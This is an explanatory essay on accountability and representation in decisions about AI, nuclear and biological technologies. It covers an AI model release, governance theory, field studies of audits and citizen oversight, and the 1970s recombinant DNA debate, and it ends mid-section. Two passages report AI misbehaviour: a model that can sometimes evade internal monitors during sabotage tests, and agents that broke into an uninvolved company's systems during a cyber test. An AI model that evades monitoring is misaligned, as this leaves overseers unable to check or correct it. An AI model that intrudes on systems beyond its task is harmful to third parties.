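# Accountability, representation and stakeholder governance in decisions about AI and other powerful technologies

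## What accountability, representation and stakeholder governance mean

A small number of people in companies, laboratories and governments decide how to introduce powerful technologies such as nuclear reactors, engineered organisms and artificial intelligence (AI). Most people affected by these decisions have no part in them. Accountability, representation and stakeholder governance are ways of closing that gap. A decision-maker is accountable when it must explain its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Representation means that some people act for others who are absent. Stakeholder governance gives a formal part in decisions to people who are neither owners nor officials, such as workers, users or neighbours. Theorists disagree about who should have these things and why, partly because they use the same word for different arrangements.

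### A release decision

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model Astra had reached "Critical", the top level on the company's own scale of cybersecurity risk. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-defended systems, without a human steering each step. In the same post, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later but limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

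OpenAI made that decision itself, using a scale from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which Fortune (2026) describes as an internal policy. Under the April 2025 version, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and assessed its own safeguards, and it can change the rules. In 2025 it committed to halting development of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, when Astra was close to the Critical threshold, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document. OpenAI may have good reasons for the rewrite, since nobody in 2025 had a Critical model to write rules about, but the company itself decides whether those reasons are good enough.

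A mistake would do great harm to other people. OpenAI defines the "severe harm" it wants to prevent as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Losses like that fall first on whoever owns or relies on the attacked systems. This has already happened on a small scale. During a cyber test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the decision to run the test. A court might make OpenAI cover some of a loss, but only after the harm had occurred.

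Outsiders also stand to gain. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that Mozilla has begun fixing 81 serious flaws in its Firefox browser that OpenAI's researchers found with GPT-6 Cyber, a later model with the same rating. Economists use the term "externalities" for costs and benefits that fall on people other than the decision-maker. Here there are both, so holding the model back would also have harmed people, though less visibly.

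### Answering to a forum

OpenAI published a good deal about Astra, but publication supplies only some of the seven elements in Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, Bovens thought that the word had come to cover every kind of good intention, and he proposed a narrow meaning that an observer can check. It requires an actor, whose conduct is in question, and a forum, the body to which the actor answers.

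| Bovens's element | What publishing a safety report supplies |
|---|---|
| A relationship between an actor and a forum | An actor, and readers at large in place of a forum |
| The actor has an obligation | None; a law, contract or office has to create it |
| The actor explains and justifies | Yes |
| The subject is the actor's own conduct | Yes |
| The forum can pose questions | Readers can ask, with no right to an answer |
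| The forum can pass judgement | Readers can form opinions |
| The actor may face consequences | Possibly bad publicity or lost customers |

The last row needs care because Bovens accepts informal consequences, including damage to a reputation, and counts a journalist as a possible forum, so a hostile press conference can qualify. He excludes an account that the actor gives to nobody in particular and at its own discretion. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI first disclosed that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, and it gave the importance of transparency as its reason. A company that discloses for that reason can stop if it comes to care less about transparency.

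The disclosures were still substantive. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model can sometimes evade internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage. An ordinary reader can do little with this information, but a regulator with power over the release could delay it until OpenAI explained how much evasion would have been too much.

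Consultation also fails Bovens's test because of its timing. It gathers people's views before a decision, whereas accountability concerns what the actor has already done. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, draw a similar line between accountability and checks and balances. An American president's veto stops a law before it takes effect, while impeachment punishes conduct afterwards. By that standard, requiring a company to obtain a licence before releasing a model would be a check, and an inquiry after a disaster would be accountability. Some scholars prefer a broader meaning. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, include a continuing capacity to take part in sharing power. The narrow meaning is more useful for comparing institutions, because it helps identify companies that consult widely but answer to no one, or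 that are held accountable but consult little.

### Answering to whom?

OpenAI's managers answer to a board committee that oversees their decisions. Whether that is the right body for them to answer to depends on which of Grant and Keohane's two models of accountability one accepts. Under delegation, power-holders answer to those who entrusted them with power, as ministers answer to parliament and executives to directors. Under participation, they answer to the people their actions affect.

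Grant and Keohane use the World Bank as an example. Its officials answer to their superiors and ultimately to the states that created the Bank, and to them the campaigning groups seem accountable to nobody. The campaigners say the Bank is unaccountable because it does not answer to the people its policies affect. Each side is right under its own model. A general call for "more accountability" will not settle the dispute, because the two sides want accountability to different forums.

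Both models also leave open how much freedom the power-holder has. In the delegation model, an agent must do what the principal wants, and any departure counts as failure. A trustee has duties attached to an office and uses discretion in carrying them out. Judges are trustees in this sense, because they owe no verdict to whoever appointed them and may have a duty to rule against that person. Company directors can see themselves as agents of the investors or as trustees of the company's stated mission, and two directors who differ on this may read the same safety report and vote differently.

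### Three ways of standing for other people

Not everyone can take part in a decision directly, so most people who claim a say are in practice asking for someone to speak for them. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several senses of representation in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Representatives may be authorised by the people they act for, usually through a vote. They may be descriptive representatives, who resemble the people they stand for in sex, class, occupation or opinion. Or they may represent people substantively, by acting in their interests and responding to their wishes.

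Elected authority and resemblance to the public often do not go together. Voters can elect a parliament of prosperous lawyers, which then has full authority but resembles hardly anyone who voted for it. The organisers of a mini-public draw ordinary people by lot to match the population, let them hear evidence and deliberate, and ask for their judgement. Such a group can closely match a country in age, income and schooling, but no voter chose its members or can remove them. Its opinions may still differ from the public's, since people who accept an invitation to spend weekends discussing AI may hold unusual views about it.

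Cohen and Suzor (2024) write in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that participants in consultations about AI systems often lack both a mandate to speak for absent people and the knowledge to guess at their situation. For a general-purpose model, it is hard even to say which population a sample of participants should match, because the affected public grows as people find new uses for the model.

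Substantive representation can exist without either of the other kinds. A patients' charity with no members, or a single scientist, may serve people's interests better than their elected deputies do. The weakness of claims to represent people in this way is that whoever makes them usually also checks them.

### How far "everyone affected" reaches

All this assumes we know whom the representatives should represent. A very old answer is that anyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, note a version in Justinian's Roman law and a modern one by the political scientist Robert Dahl, who applied it to governments. Many recent writers also apply it to companies and charities. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, explains that the principle is appealing because people without a say are likely to be subject to forces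 they can hardly control.

The philosopher Robert Goodin showed in 2007 that the principle would extend the vote on almost any decision to almost everyone. If only the people a decision actually affects may vote on it, nobody can list the voters beforehand, because the outcome determines who is affected and depends on who votes. Avoiding this circularity means including everyone whom any option on the ballot might affect. But a different electorate could have put different options on the ballot, so the people those options would affect have a claim to vote too. Goodin accepted this expansion of the electorate and, as Fung and Gray report, would give every person in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that possibly affects them.

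Goodin's later argument, a chapter in Fung and Gray's book (2024), relies more on facts about the world. Voting by territory made sense while neighbours had the most frequent, deep, wide-ranging and certain dealings with one another. Where people now have such dealings across borders, the same reasons support giving distant people a vote, perhaps only on the laws that affect them. The rival "all-subjected" principle, which offers a vote only to those whom a law binds, also supports giving votes to people abroad, because states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for offences such as terrorism and counterfeiting.

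*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's view that his wide reading of the principle is the only coherent one. But it argues that the principle, read this way, includes everybody and so cannot do its original job of setting the boundaries of a democratic unit.

That is a serious objection to using the principle to decide who votes, but it does not rule out weaker uses. Fung and Gray discuss giving people influence in proportion to how strongly a decision affects them, much as a school's parent–teacher association admits parents and leaves out the rest of the town. They also describe the principle as a tripwire: when a decision harms people's important interests and they have no means of influencing it, somebody should investigate. Even with proportional influence, someone must still decide which interests count and whether a possible effect is enough, as Angell and Huseby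 (2020) point out in *The All Affected Principle*. Dahl also worried that people who pay a lot of tax could claim extra votes. Still, proportional influence gives a workable answer for Astra. Nearly everyone with a computer has some stake in the release, but hospitals, electricity companies and the maintainers of widely used software have a far larger one, and consulting them would not require a worldwide election.

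### Shareholders, stakeholders and Arnstein's ladder

The same dispute has a longer history inside companies. Under shareholder control, directors answer to the shareholders, who elect them and can remove them. The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of this in 1970, arguing that executives work for the owners and are in effect levying a tax nobody authorised when they spend the owners' money on social causes. R. Edward Freeman, a management scholar, argued in 1984 that managers should attend to every group that can affect the firm's objectives or is affected by its pursuit of them. Cohen and Suzor use "public stakeholders" for those outside an AI company who depend on its products, have an interest in them or are affected by them.

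Friedman's position is the delegation model applied to business, while stakeholder governance moves towards participation. Michael Jensen, another economist, objected in 2001 that managers who must serve everybody have no single measure to be judged by, so a duty to stakeholders may leave them less accountable than before. This is a serious objection to duties merely to consider people, such as those of directors in a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), but a weaker one to rules that give people seats on the board. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers fill half the seats on the supervisory board, although the chair, normally from the shareholders' side, can break a tie. Those workers can question management and vote on who runs the company.

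Sherry Arnstein published her ladder of citizen participation in 1969, after working on American urban programmes. Its eight rungs rank arrangements by how much power they give citizens. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials try to educate or "cure" the public. Arnstein called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism, because people may hear and speak but cannot make anyone heed them. On the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, citizens share the final decision or make it themselves. The step up from tokenism resembles the difference between an advisory decision, which the body receiving it may ignore, and a binding one, which that body must carry out.

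OpenAI's posts about Astra belong on the rung of informing. Corporate consultations generally sit a little higher, but Cohen and Suzor observe that companies tend to control the questions and keep the right to decide which recommendations are feasible. In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) propose a demanding test of real control, which is whether participants can refuse to have the system developed at all. Companies seldom offer that option.

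However, the top rung, full control by residents, is not always best. If one town's residents had full control over a laboratory whose accidents could spread to a neighboring town, the neighbors would be no better off than if a company controlled it.

### A right to a say, or better decisions

Maas and Moreno Inglés distinguish two goals people have in wanting these arrangements. The instrumental goal is a system that works better or suits its users better. The intrinsic goal is to include the people a technology affects because doing so is right in itself, as a matter of freedom and equality.

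The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that the intrinsic case is strong enough for AI. In Maas and Moreno Inglés's summary, he argues that participation takes money and time and can produce worse-informed decisions, so it needs a justification such as coercive power over people or a pervasive effect on their lives. He thinks AI by itself adds neither. Maas and Moreno Inglés answer that nobody in a modern society can opt out of AI once medicine, finance and the courts rely on it. This stretches the word "coercion" a long way. Astra suggests a plainer justification, which is that people are exposed to risks they never agreed to run. For example, a hospital may suffer an attack made possible by a model it has never used. But exposure to risk might entitle the hospital to protection and compensation without entitling it to a vote. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* makes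 a version of this point, arguing that appeals to the principle leave it unclear what exactly is wrong with being affected.

Evidence also affects the two reasons differently. If researchers found that citizens' panels made worse choices than expert committees, someone who wanted panels for their results would have to redesign them or give them up, while someone who believes people have a right to a say might accept the worse choices in order to respect that right. Advocates often move between the two positions without saying so, which makes their proposals hard to test.

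Four questions bring these distinctions to bear on a particular decision, whether a company, a laboratory or a ministry takes it:

1. Who decides? This means whoever can actually say yes or no, who may not be the person announcing the result.
2. Who can make them answer? A forum counts if it can demand an explanation and if consequences may follow from its judgement.
3. Who bears the consequences, including the benefits that a refusal would forgo?
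4. What say do those people have, through whom, and is it binding or advisory?

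## Why answering to those affected should improve decisions, and when it does not

Anyone who supports accountability or representation for its results has to explain how it would change what decision-makers do. The usual explanation starts from externalities. A company that receives only part of the gain from a project, and can lose only part of what the project might destroy, will sometimes go ahead with a project that leaves society as a whole worse off.

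### A project worth refusing

Suppose a project would bring society benefits worth 100 but carries a 2% chance of an accident costing 10,000. The expected loss is 200, so the project would leave society 100 worse off on average and should not go ahead. The developer keeps only 20 of the benefit, while the other 80 goes to customers and the wider public. It can lose at most 500, because that is all it owns and a bankrupt company pays no further damages. Its expected loss is therefore only 10, which leaves it an expected net gain of 10, so it proceeds. It can make this choice even if it knows the exact risk and wishes nobody any harm.

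Accountability can change the developer's calculation by making it bear more of the loss. If a court could take more than 1,000 from it after an accident, its expected loss would exceed 20 and it would stop. Liability for just over a tenth of the damage is enough here, but only if the developer can pay, from reserves or insurance, since a company that owns 500 loses only 500 even if the judgment is for 10,000.

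Representation works by changing what the decision-maker cares about. Outsiders stand to gain 80 and face a 2% chance of losing 9,500, an expected loss of 190, so they expect to be 110 worse off. Suppose their representatives have enough influence to make the company give outsiders' welfare a fraction *w* of the weight it gives its own. The project is then worth 10 − 110*w* to the company. This is negative once *w* exceeds 1/11, or about 0.09, so a company that cares about outsiders a tenth as much as about itself would refuse.

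A small amount of either remedy appears to be enough because the project is bad for society by a wide margin. If the accident risk were 1.1%, just above the level society should accept, stopping the project would require liability above about 1,800 or a weight on others' welfare above about 0.6.

Too much liability causes the opposite mistake. The highest risk a decision-maker will accept is the benefit it counts divided by the loss it counts:

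| Who decides | Benefit counted | Loss counted | Highest risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Developer that can lose 500 | 20 | 500 | 4% |
| Developer liable for 2,000 | 20 | 2,000 | 1% |
| Developer liable for 10,000 | 20 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Overseer who gets blame for accidents and no credit for benefits | 0 | Any | 0% |

A project with a 0.5% risk would leave society 50 better off. A developer liable for all the damage would turn it down because it receives only a fifth of the benefit. The overseer in the last row would turn down any project with any risk. This overseer is realistic because, after an accident, the victims' families can find out which official signed the approval, but patients seldom know that a drug kept off the market would have saved them. Critics of nuclear regulation complain of the same asymmetry.

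A decision-maker who gave others' welfare full weight would avoid both mistakes, because they would count both the 80 that outsiders gain and the 9,500 they may lose. This is a reason to prefer representation to punishment, but only if the representatives speak for the people who stand to gain as well as for those at risk. A panel of a plant's nearest neighbours would tend to be too cautious, like the timid overseer.

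### Many judgements or a few good ones

The example so far assumes that everyone knows the risk is 2%. If the developer sincerely believed it was 0.5%, even perfect concern for strangers would not stop the project, because by its own estimate society would gain. Concern for others does not correct a wrong estimate. A second argument for widening decisions, that many people judge better than one, addresses this problem.

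In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that adding independent voters makes a majority more likely to be right if each voter is right more than half the time, and less likely if each is right less than half the time. Suppose three people vote independently on a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, and each is right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such voters, it is right about 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time with three voters and about 2% with 101.

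Independence matters as much as competence. If all 101 members of a panel follow the same safety report, and the report is right 60% of the time, then the panel is also right only 60% of the time. If they follow the report on half of all questions and judge the rest independently, each with the same 60% accuracy, the majority is right about 79% of the time overall. An organiser can easily add voters, but it is much harder to find people who have not all learned about a new technology from the company that makes it.

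The political theorist Hélène Landemore builds a general case for democracy on results like Condorcet's. In *Democratic Reason* (2013) she argues that a decision in which everyone takes part will tend to be better than one left to a few, however able they are. Her argument covers both voting and discussion, and the part about discussion relies on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. According to the theorem, a random group of varied problem-solvers can, under certain conditions, beat a group of the individually best ones. The best solvers tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places, while in a varied group somebody can usually find the next step. Nobody knows in advance whose way of thinking a future problem will require, so Landemore would include everyone, or choose people by lot where there are too many. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that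 the theorem is mathematically trivial and cannot support such broad conclusions.

The philosopher Jason Brennan accepts Condorcet's arithmetic but thinks many voters are less than 50% likely to choose correctly. His *Against Democracy* (2016) cites decades of surveys that found citizens lacking basic political knowledge, and argues that their errors do not cancel out because they run in the same direction. Voters have little reason to study because a single vote almost never changes a result. Brennan compares the electorate to a jury that convicts a man without attending to the evidence. He argues that such a verdict would not bind the defendant, and that people have the same right to competence when a political decision is imposed on them. He is open to giving knowledgeable people more power, for example through extra votes or a veto.

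The project with the 2% risk is a difficult case for both of them. The developer's engineers may be the only people who can estimate the risk properly, which supports Brennan. Yet the developer would accept risks of up to 4% when society should accept only 1%, and more knowledge would not close that gap, because it comes from who bears the harm. Brennan's competent few would therefore also have to be disinterested, but the people who know most about a new technology usually work for the companies that sell it. Citizens drawn by lot have no such stake, but they might do worse than chance if they had to estimate the accident rate without help.

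Even if experts only estimate the risk and citizens decide how much of it is acceptable, the experts still influence that decision, because they choose which accidents to model and the citizens hear about no others. In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues for democratic control of AI. He thinks expert testimony can make up for a panel's lack of knowledge, but only where rival experts can contradict each other. Otherwise the experts may capture the panel. He also wants to limit the number of such bodies, because democratic decisions take a lot of resources and most algorithms matter little.

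In *We need to democratize AI*, Landemore and Tasioulas propose that AI companies answer to citizens' assemblies. They treat a duty on decision-makers to give reasons as the most basic form of accountability. This duty should help correct factual mistakes, because other people can check the reasons. It does much less about incentives, since the developer with 20 to gain and 500 to lose can give good reasons for a project that pays.

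### Capture, organisation, secrecy and speed

Both arguments assume that an overseer works for the public. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that this is usually wrong, because industries obtain the regulation they want and shape it to their own benefit, above all by keeping competitors out. One of his examples was the American Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

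The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why the public seldom prevents this. If the figures in the example above are in millions of dollars, the developer expects to gain $10 million from approval and could sensibly spend most of that on lawyers and lobbyists. The outsiders expect to lose $110 million in total, but if there are ten million of them, each loses only $11. Few people will give up a day's work to attend a hearing over $11, especially when they can benefit from other people's attendance without going themselves, which Olson called free-riding. The outsiders may therefore not turn up at all, even though they have eleven times as much at stake, and most of the comments at a consultation open to everyone may come from the developer.

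Reserving seats for stakeholders only partly solves the problem, because groups that already have an office and a staff are best placed to fill them.

An overseer also depends on the developer for facts. A company that knows the risk is 2% can report 0.5%, making a project that society should refuse look like one it should welcome. The company could be required to publish its evidence, except where publication would be dangerous, as with the details of an unpatched security flaw. A small forum sworn to secrecy can see such material, but it is easier to capture than a large public one because outsiders cannot check its work.

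Deliberation also takes time. If the benefit of 100 arrives evenly over ten years, a year spent questioning the developer loses 10 whenever the project turns out to be sound. Landemore and Tasioulas grant that concentrated power is quick and efficient, but think these qualities make foolish decisions more likely. How much the delay matters depends on the decision. A company that discovers intruders in its network has hours to act, so a forum can only judge its response afterwards. A product launch that engineers have been preparing for a year leaves plenty of time for questions.

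### Audits and elections

Economists have tested several of these mechanisms in the field, usually by comparing communities or companies that were given an arrangement by a lottery or a change in the law with similar ones that were not. The clearest results are about officials who faced a real chance of losing something.

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 for the work, more than its annual budget. After the money arrived but before building began, randomly selected villages learned that the central government's audit agency would certainly inspect their project. The other villages had about a 4% chance of an audit. To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, surveyors priced the materials at local suppliers, and interviewers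 asked villagers what they had earned. Olken compared the real cost with what each village claimed to have spent. About 27.7% of spending was missing in villages without the certain audit and 19.2% in villages with it.

The estimate is rather imprecise. For the roads alone, it just misses the usual 5% level of statistical significance, and in one version of the analysis the reduction shrinks from 8.5 percentage points to 4.8. But the result is firmer when Olken includes the smaller works attached to the roads. On a simple comparison, the audits also paid for themselves, since they cost $335 per village and reduced theft by $468.

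The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the auditors' corrections, because villages audited only after construction did no worse than those also audited during it. This is surprising because the auditors could prove little. They found fault in 90% of villages, but mostly over missing receipts and skipped procedures, and prosecutions were rare. However, they read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, and Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6% where the village head faced an election within two years. Abuse may have grown in hiring, which the auditors did not check. Relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road for pay, in a population where 30% of households had such work.

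Evidence on elections themselves comes from Brazil, where the federal government chose municipalities at random and audited how they spent federal money. Ferraz and Finan (2010), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the audit reports to compare how much was misappropriated by mayors who could run for re-election and by mayors whom a term limit barred from running. Those who could run again misappropriated 27% less. An earlier draft, *Electoral Accountability and Corruption in Local Governments* (Ferraz and Finan, 2007), reported a larger difference. Mayors in their final term took 57% more, which means the others took about 36% less.

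*Brazilian electoral system*, a summary of the study by the Brazilian institute IDP, lists it as a randomised trial with 476 observations, but the lottery determined only the audits, not whether a mayor was in a first or final term. Mayors in a final term have more experience and have already won re-election once, so such differences may explain part of the gap.

Ferraz and Finan found a wider gap where people had less access to information and courts were less likely to punish. Perhaps the press and the courts already restrain every mayor in the better-served places, so the prospect of re-election adds less there. Voters do respond to what they learn. A companion paper, *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2006), compared municipalities audited before an election with those audited afterwards. Publishing the audits beforehand cut the sitting mayor's chance of re-election by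 about 20%, and by more where there was a local radio station. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, a later analysis of the same programme, adds that an audit can lead to prosecution, and that a mayor who expects another audit has a reason to behave. All of these effects depend on somebody who can remove or punish the mayor.

### Villagers and patients as overseers

Olken also tested the idea that the people who will use a road should watch over its builders. The road programme already required officials to explain their spending at open village meetings, which usually drew 30 to 50 people, mostly from the village elite. In some randomly chosen villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations. In others, it added an anonymous comment form that villagers could drop into a sealed box.

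Invitations drew about 15 more villagers to each meeting, a rise of roughly 40%, and nearly all of them came from outside the elite. But fewer than one extra person spoke on average, and serious action, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back, remained very rare even with the comment forms. Total missing spending fell by between 1.5 and 3 percentage points, which Olken could not distinguish from no effect.

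In the villages with invitations, the average combines a fall of between 14 and 22 percentage points in theft of wages with no fall in theft of materials. Olson would have predicted this difference, because a labourer who exposes stolen wages may get his own money back, whereas exposing stolen gravel gives everyone a slightly better road. Ignorance does not seem to explain it, because the villagers' suspicions were correlated with overcharging for materials but not with missing wages. The villagers guarded the smaller part of the money, since labour made up only 20% of the spending and materials 68%.

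The comment forms reduced missing spending only when schools handed them out, by 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the method of analysis. When neighbourhood heads distributed the forms, they had no effect, and the comments that came back were more favourable even though more money was missing. The heads had apparently given the forms to their friends, a small-scale form of capture that required only control over who received them.

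For a time, the best evidence for oversight by citizens came from Uganda. *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) reported a randomised trial in 50 rural health centres. At half of them, local organisations gave residents information about the centre's performance and brought residents and staff together to agree on improvements. After a year, deaths among children under five were about a third lower around these centres than around the others. VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?* reports that staff absences fell, more people used the centres, and the benefits were still there after four years.

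Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, modelled a much larger trial on this one. It covered 376 Ugandan health centres, half of which received only parts of the programme. The main comparison uses the other 187 and the 7,288 nearby households that the researchers followed. The programme gave residents and staff report cards comparing their centre with others in the district. An average of about 100 residents attended each community meeting, after which residents and staff signed a joint plan. The organisers returned every six months to check on it.

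Twenty months later, the quality of care had improved by 0.07 standard deviations and patients' satisfaction by about 0.08. Both changes are well below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call a weak effect, but the centres also became 5.9 percentage points less likely to run out of key drugs. The trial found no improvement in citizens' monitoring of staff, use of the centres or child deaths, and was large enough to rule out sizeable improvements. Staff seem to have improved a little in response to the programme itself, without extra pressure from patients.

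Raffler and colleagues offer two explanations that apply well beyond clinics. The first is that patients could see poor results but could not tell whether lazy staff or a lack of government money had caused them, and staff could always blame the government. The second is that even patients who knew who was at fault could not punish anyone. Local government officials do have that power, and where they chose to attend the meetings, the effect on the quality of care was nearly twice as large. This is weak evidence, since officials may have attended where things were already going well, but it fits the results from Indonesia.

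The results of the two Ugandan trials may be compatible. Health conditions improved a great deal in the ten years between them, and the programme still reduced child deaths in the areas of the later trial where they were most common. Information and encouragement may help most where services are very bad. A programme can therefore stop working in the same country within a decade, which is a reason for caution in applying results from clinics to laboratories.

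### Reserved seats and worker directors

Giving a group the power to decide differs from asking it to watch someone else decide. Since the mid-1990s, India has reserved the leadership of a third of its village councils, chosen at random, for women. In *Women as Policy Makers*, Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004) compared 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan and found that leaders of each sex invested more in what their own sex needed. Complaints to the councils give some idea of those needs. In West Bengal, drinking water made up 31% of women's complaints and 17% of men's, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Women Policy Makers on Public Goods in India*.

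These women could have governed differently because they tended to be poorer and less experienced than male leaders, or because they expected to lose the next election. According to J-PAL, a research centre that runs and summarises such trials, the researchers checked these explanations and found no evidence for them. The study is good evidence that resemblance between leaders and citizens can change decisions, at least when the leader has real power over the budget. It does not show that villages as a whole became better off. Money spent on wells could not be spent on what the men had asked for, so the reform changed whose welfare counted most. Whether that is an improvement depends on how little women's welfare counted before.

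A German reform made it possible to test the effect of giving workers a smaller share of power. Until 1994, every German stock corporation had to give workers a third of the seats on its supervisory board. The reform removed this duty for corporations founded after 10 August 1994, unless they grew beyond 500 employees, and kept it for those founded earlier. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared companies founded shortly before and after that date. As a further check, it examined limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

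*Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) reports that worker directors have an effect on wages close to zero, and can rule out one larger than about 4%. Workers' share of revenue did not change either. Some economists had expected higher wages, and Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted in 1979 that workers would consume the company's assets and investors would stay away. Investment did not fall and may have risen, though it is unclear by how much. A summary of the 2021 study puts long-term capital stocks 40 to 50% higher in companies with worker directors, while Jäger and Schoefer now describe capital intensity as only slightly higher.

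There is therefore good evidence that worker directors do little harm, but much weaker evidence that they improve decisions. Jäger and Schoefer's first explanation for the small effects is that workers held a minority of the seats, so shareholders could always outvote them. They add that many European workplaces already consult workers informally, and that unions and labour law deal with much of what worker directors might have fixed. A 1991 Finnish law let companies and workers negotiate the form of representation, and the result was usually closer to sharing information than to sharing power. Wages rose slightly there, and productivity rose more. Giving workers a voice but no veto may help a company learn what they know, but that is a different benefit from stopping managers who want to do something dangerous.

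### From village roads to rare disasters

In these studies, behaviour changed most clearly when an official could lose an election or be publicly disgraced, or when a previously neglected group took over the decision. Information and meetings alone achieved little, except where individuals had their own money to recover or services were very poor. There are reasons to expect some of these arrangements to work less well for decisions about reactors, pathogens and AI models.

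Olken could dig up a road and measure the missing gravel, but the risk of a rare disaster usually leaves nothing to measure. If each project carries a 2% chance of an accident, a developer has a 67% chance of completing twenty projects without one. If the risk is 0.5%, that chance is 90%. A clean record is the most likely outcome in both cases, so voters who judge by results will reward the reckless developer along with the careful one. An official who approves one 2% project a year for four years has a 92% chance of leaving office without an accident, so the prospect of re-election, which seems to have restrained Brazilian mayors, would hardly restrain this official.

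Audits may carry over better, because an auditor can examine conduct before anything has gone wrong. The Indonesian auditors mostly found faulty paperwork, but among the villages they audited, a score one standard deviation better on the administrative checklist went with 5.5 percentage points less missing money. An inspector can likewise check whether a laboratory ran the safety tests it promised, though none of these studies shows whether good procedure predicts safety as well as it predicted honesty in Java. A company inspected for one kind of risk may also become careless about another that nobody inspects, much as relatives turned up on the payroll in Indonesia.

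Free-riding is likely to be worse than in the villages. Protection from a disaster is more like the gravel than the wages, because everyone shares it and no one can claim a portion back. On this evidence, inviting the general public to monitor a developer would achieve little. People with a large and specific stake, such as the developer's own workers or a hospital that runs its software, have more reason to keep watching, provided they can get the facts and someone with power will act on their reports.

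Giving those affected seats on a laboratory's board raises a harder problem, because their representatives would have to judge a small probability that no one can observe, using estimates from the laboratory's own staff. An Indian council leader choosing between a well and a road, by contrast, knew what each was for and could see afterwards whether it had been built. Public representatives would need independent experts and enough votes to affect decisions. With a third of the seats, as in the German companies, they could question the managers about a risky release but could still be outvoted.

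## Recombinant DNA: scientists at Asilomar and citizens in Cambridge, 1973–1977

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms, usually so that a bacterium can copy the result. In the early 1970s some of these scientists feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, or genes for antibiotic resistance, might escape from a laboratory and spread among people.

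Scientists in the field raised the alarm themselves. In June 1973 the biochemist Herbert Boyer told a conference in New Hampshire about an enzyme that could splice DNA from different sources, and the next morning the participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. The Academy turned to Paul Berg of Stanford. Berg had planned to put a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment in 1971 after a colleague telephoned to object.

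In July 1974 Berg's committee asked scientists worldwide to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would link the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The committee could not punish anyone who continued, and continuing would have given a scientist a head start over rivals. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that scientists stopped anyway. He became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, in 1975, so he was well informed but not neutral.

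### Who came to Asilomar

The committee also called for an international meeting of "involved scientists", held at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. Berg settled the final list. He and the other organisers looked for people who were using the technique, planned to use it or knew something useful about its hazards, and they kept the numbers down to make discussion franker. A few lawyers and company scientists also came. The journalists had to agree to publish nothing until the conference ended.

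Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, sent an open letter saying that the public should take part in decisions of this kind and that the pause should continue until it did. Participants at the meeting never formally discussed the letter. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) reports that Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, later said most people read it and threw it away. None of the group's members attended. One of them, Jonathan King, thought that a single left-winger among 150 scientists would have been "a set-up", which is a reasonable worry whenever critics are given only one seat.

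Matthew Meselson was also missing, apparently because nobody invited him. He had isolated the first enzyme of the kind the new technique relied on, and had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons. Brenner also recalled that older scientists did the real talking, although graduate students and technicians would be among the first to fall ill if a dangerous bacterium got out.

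### What the scientists discussed

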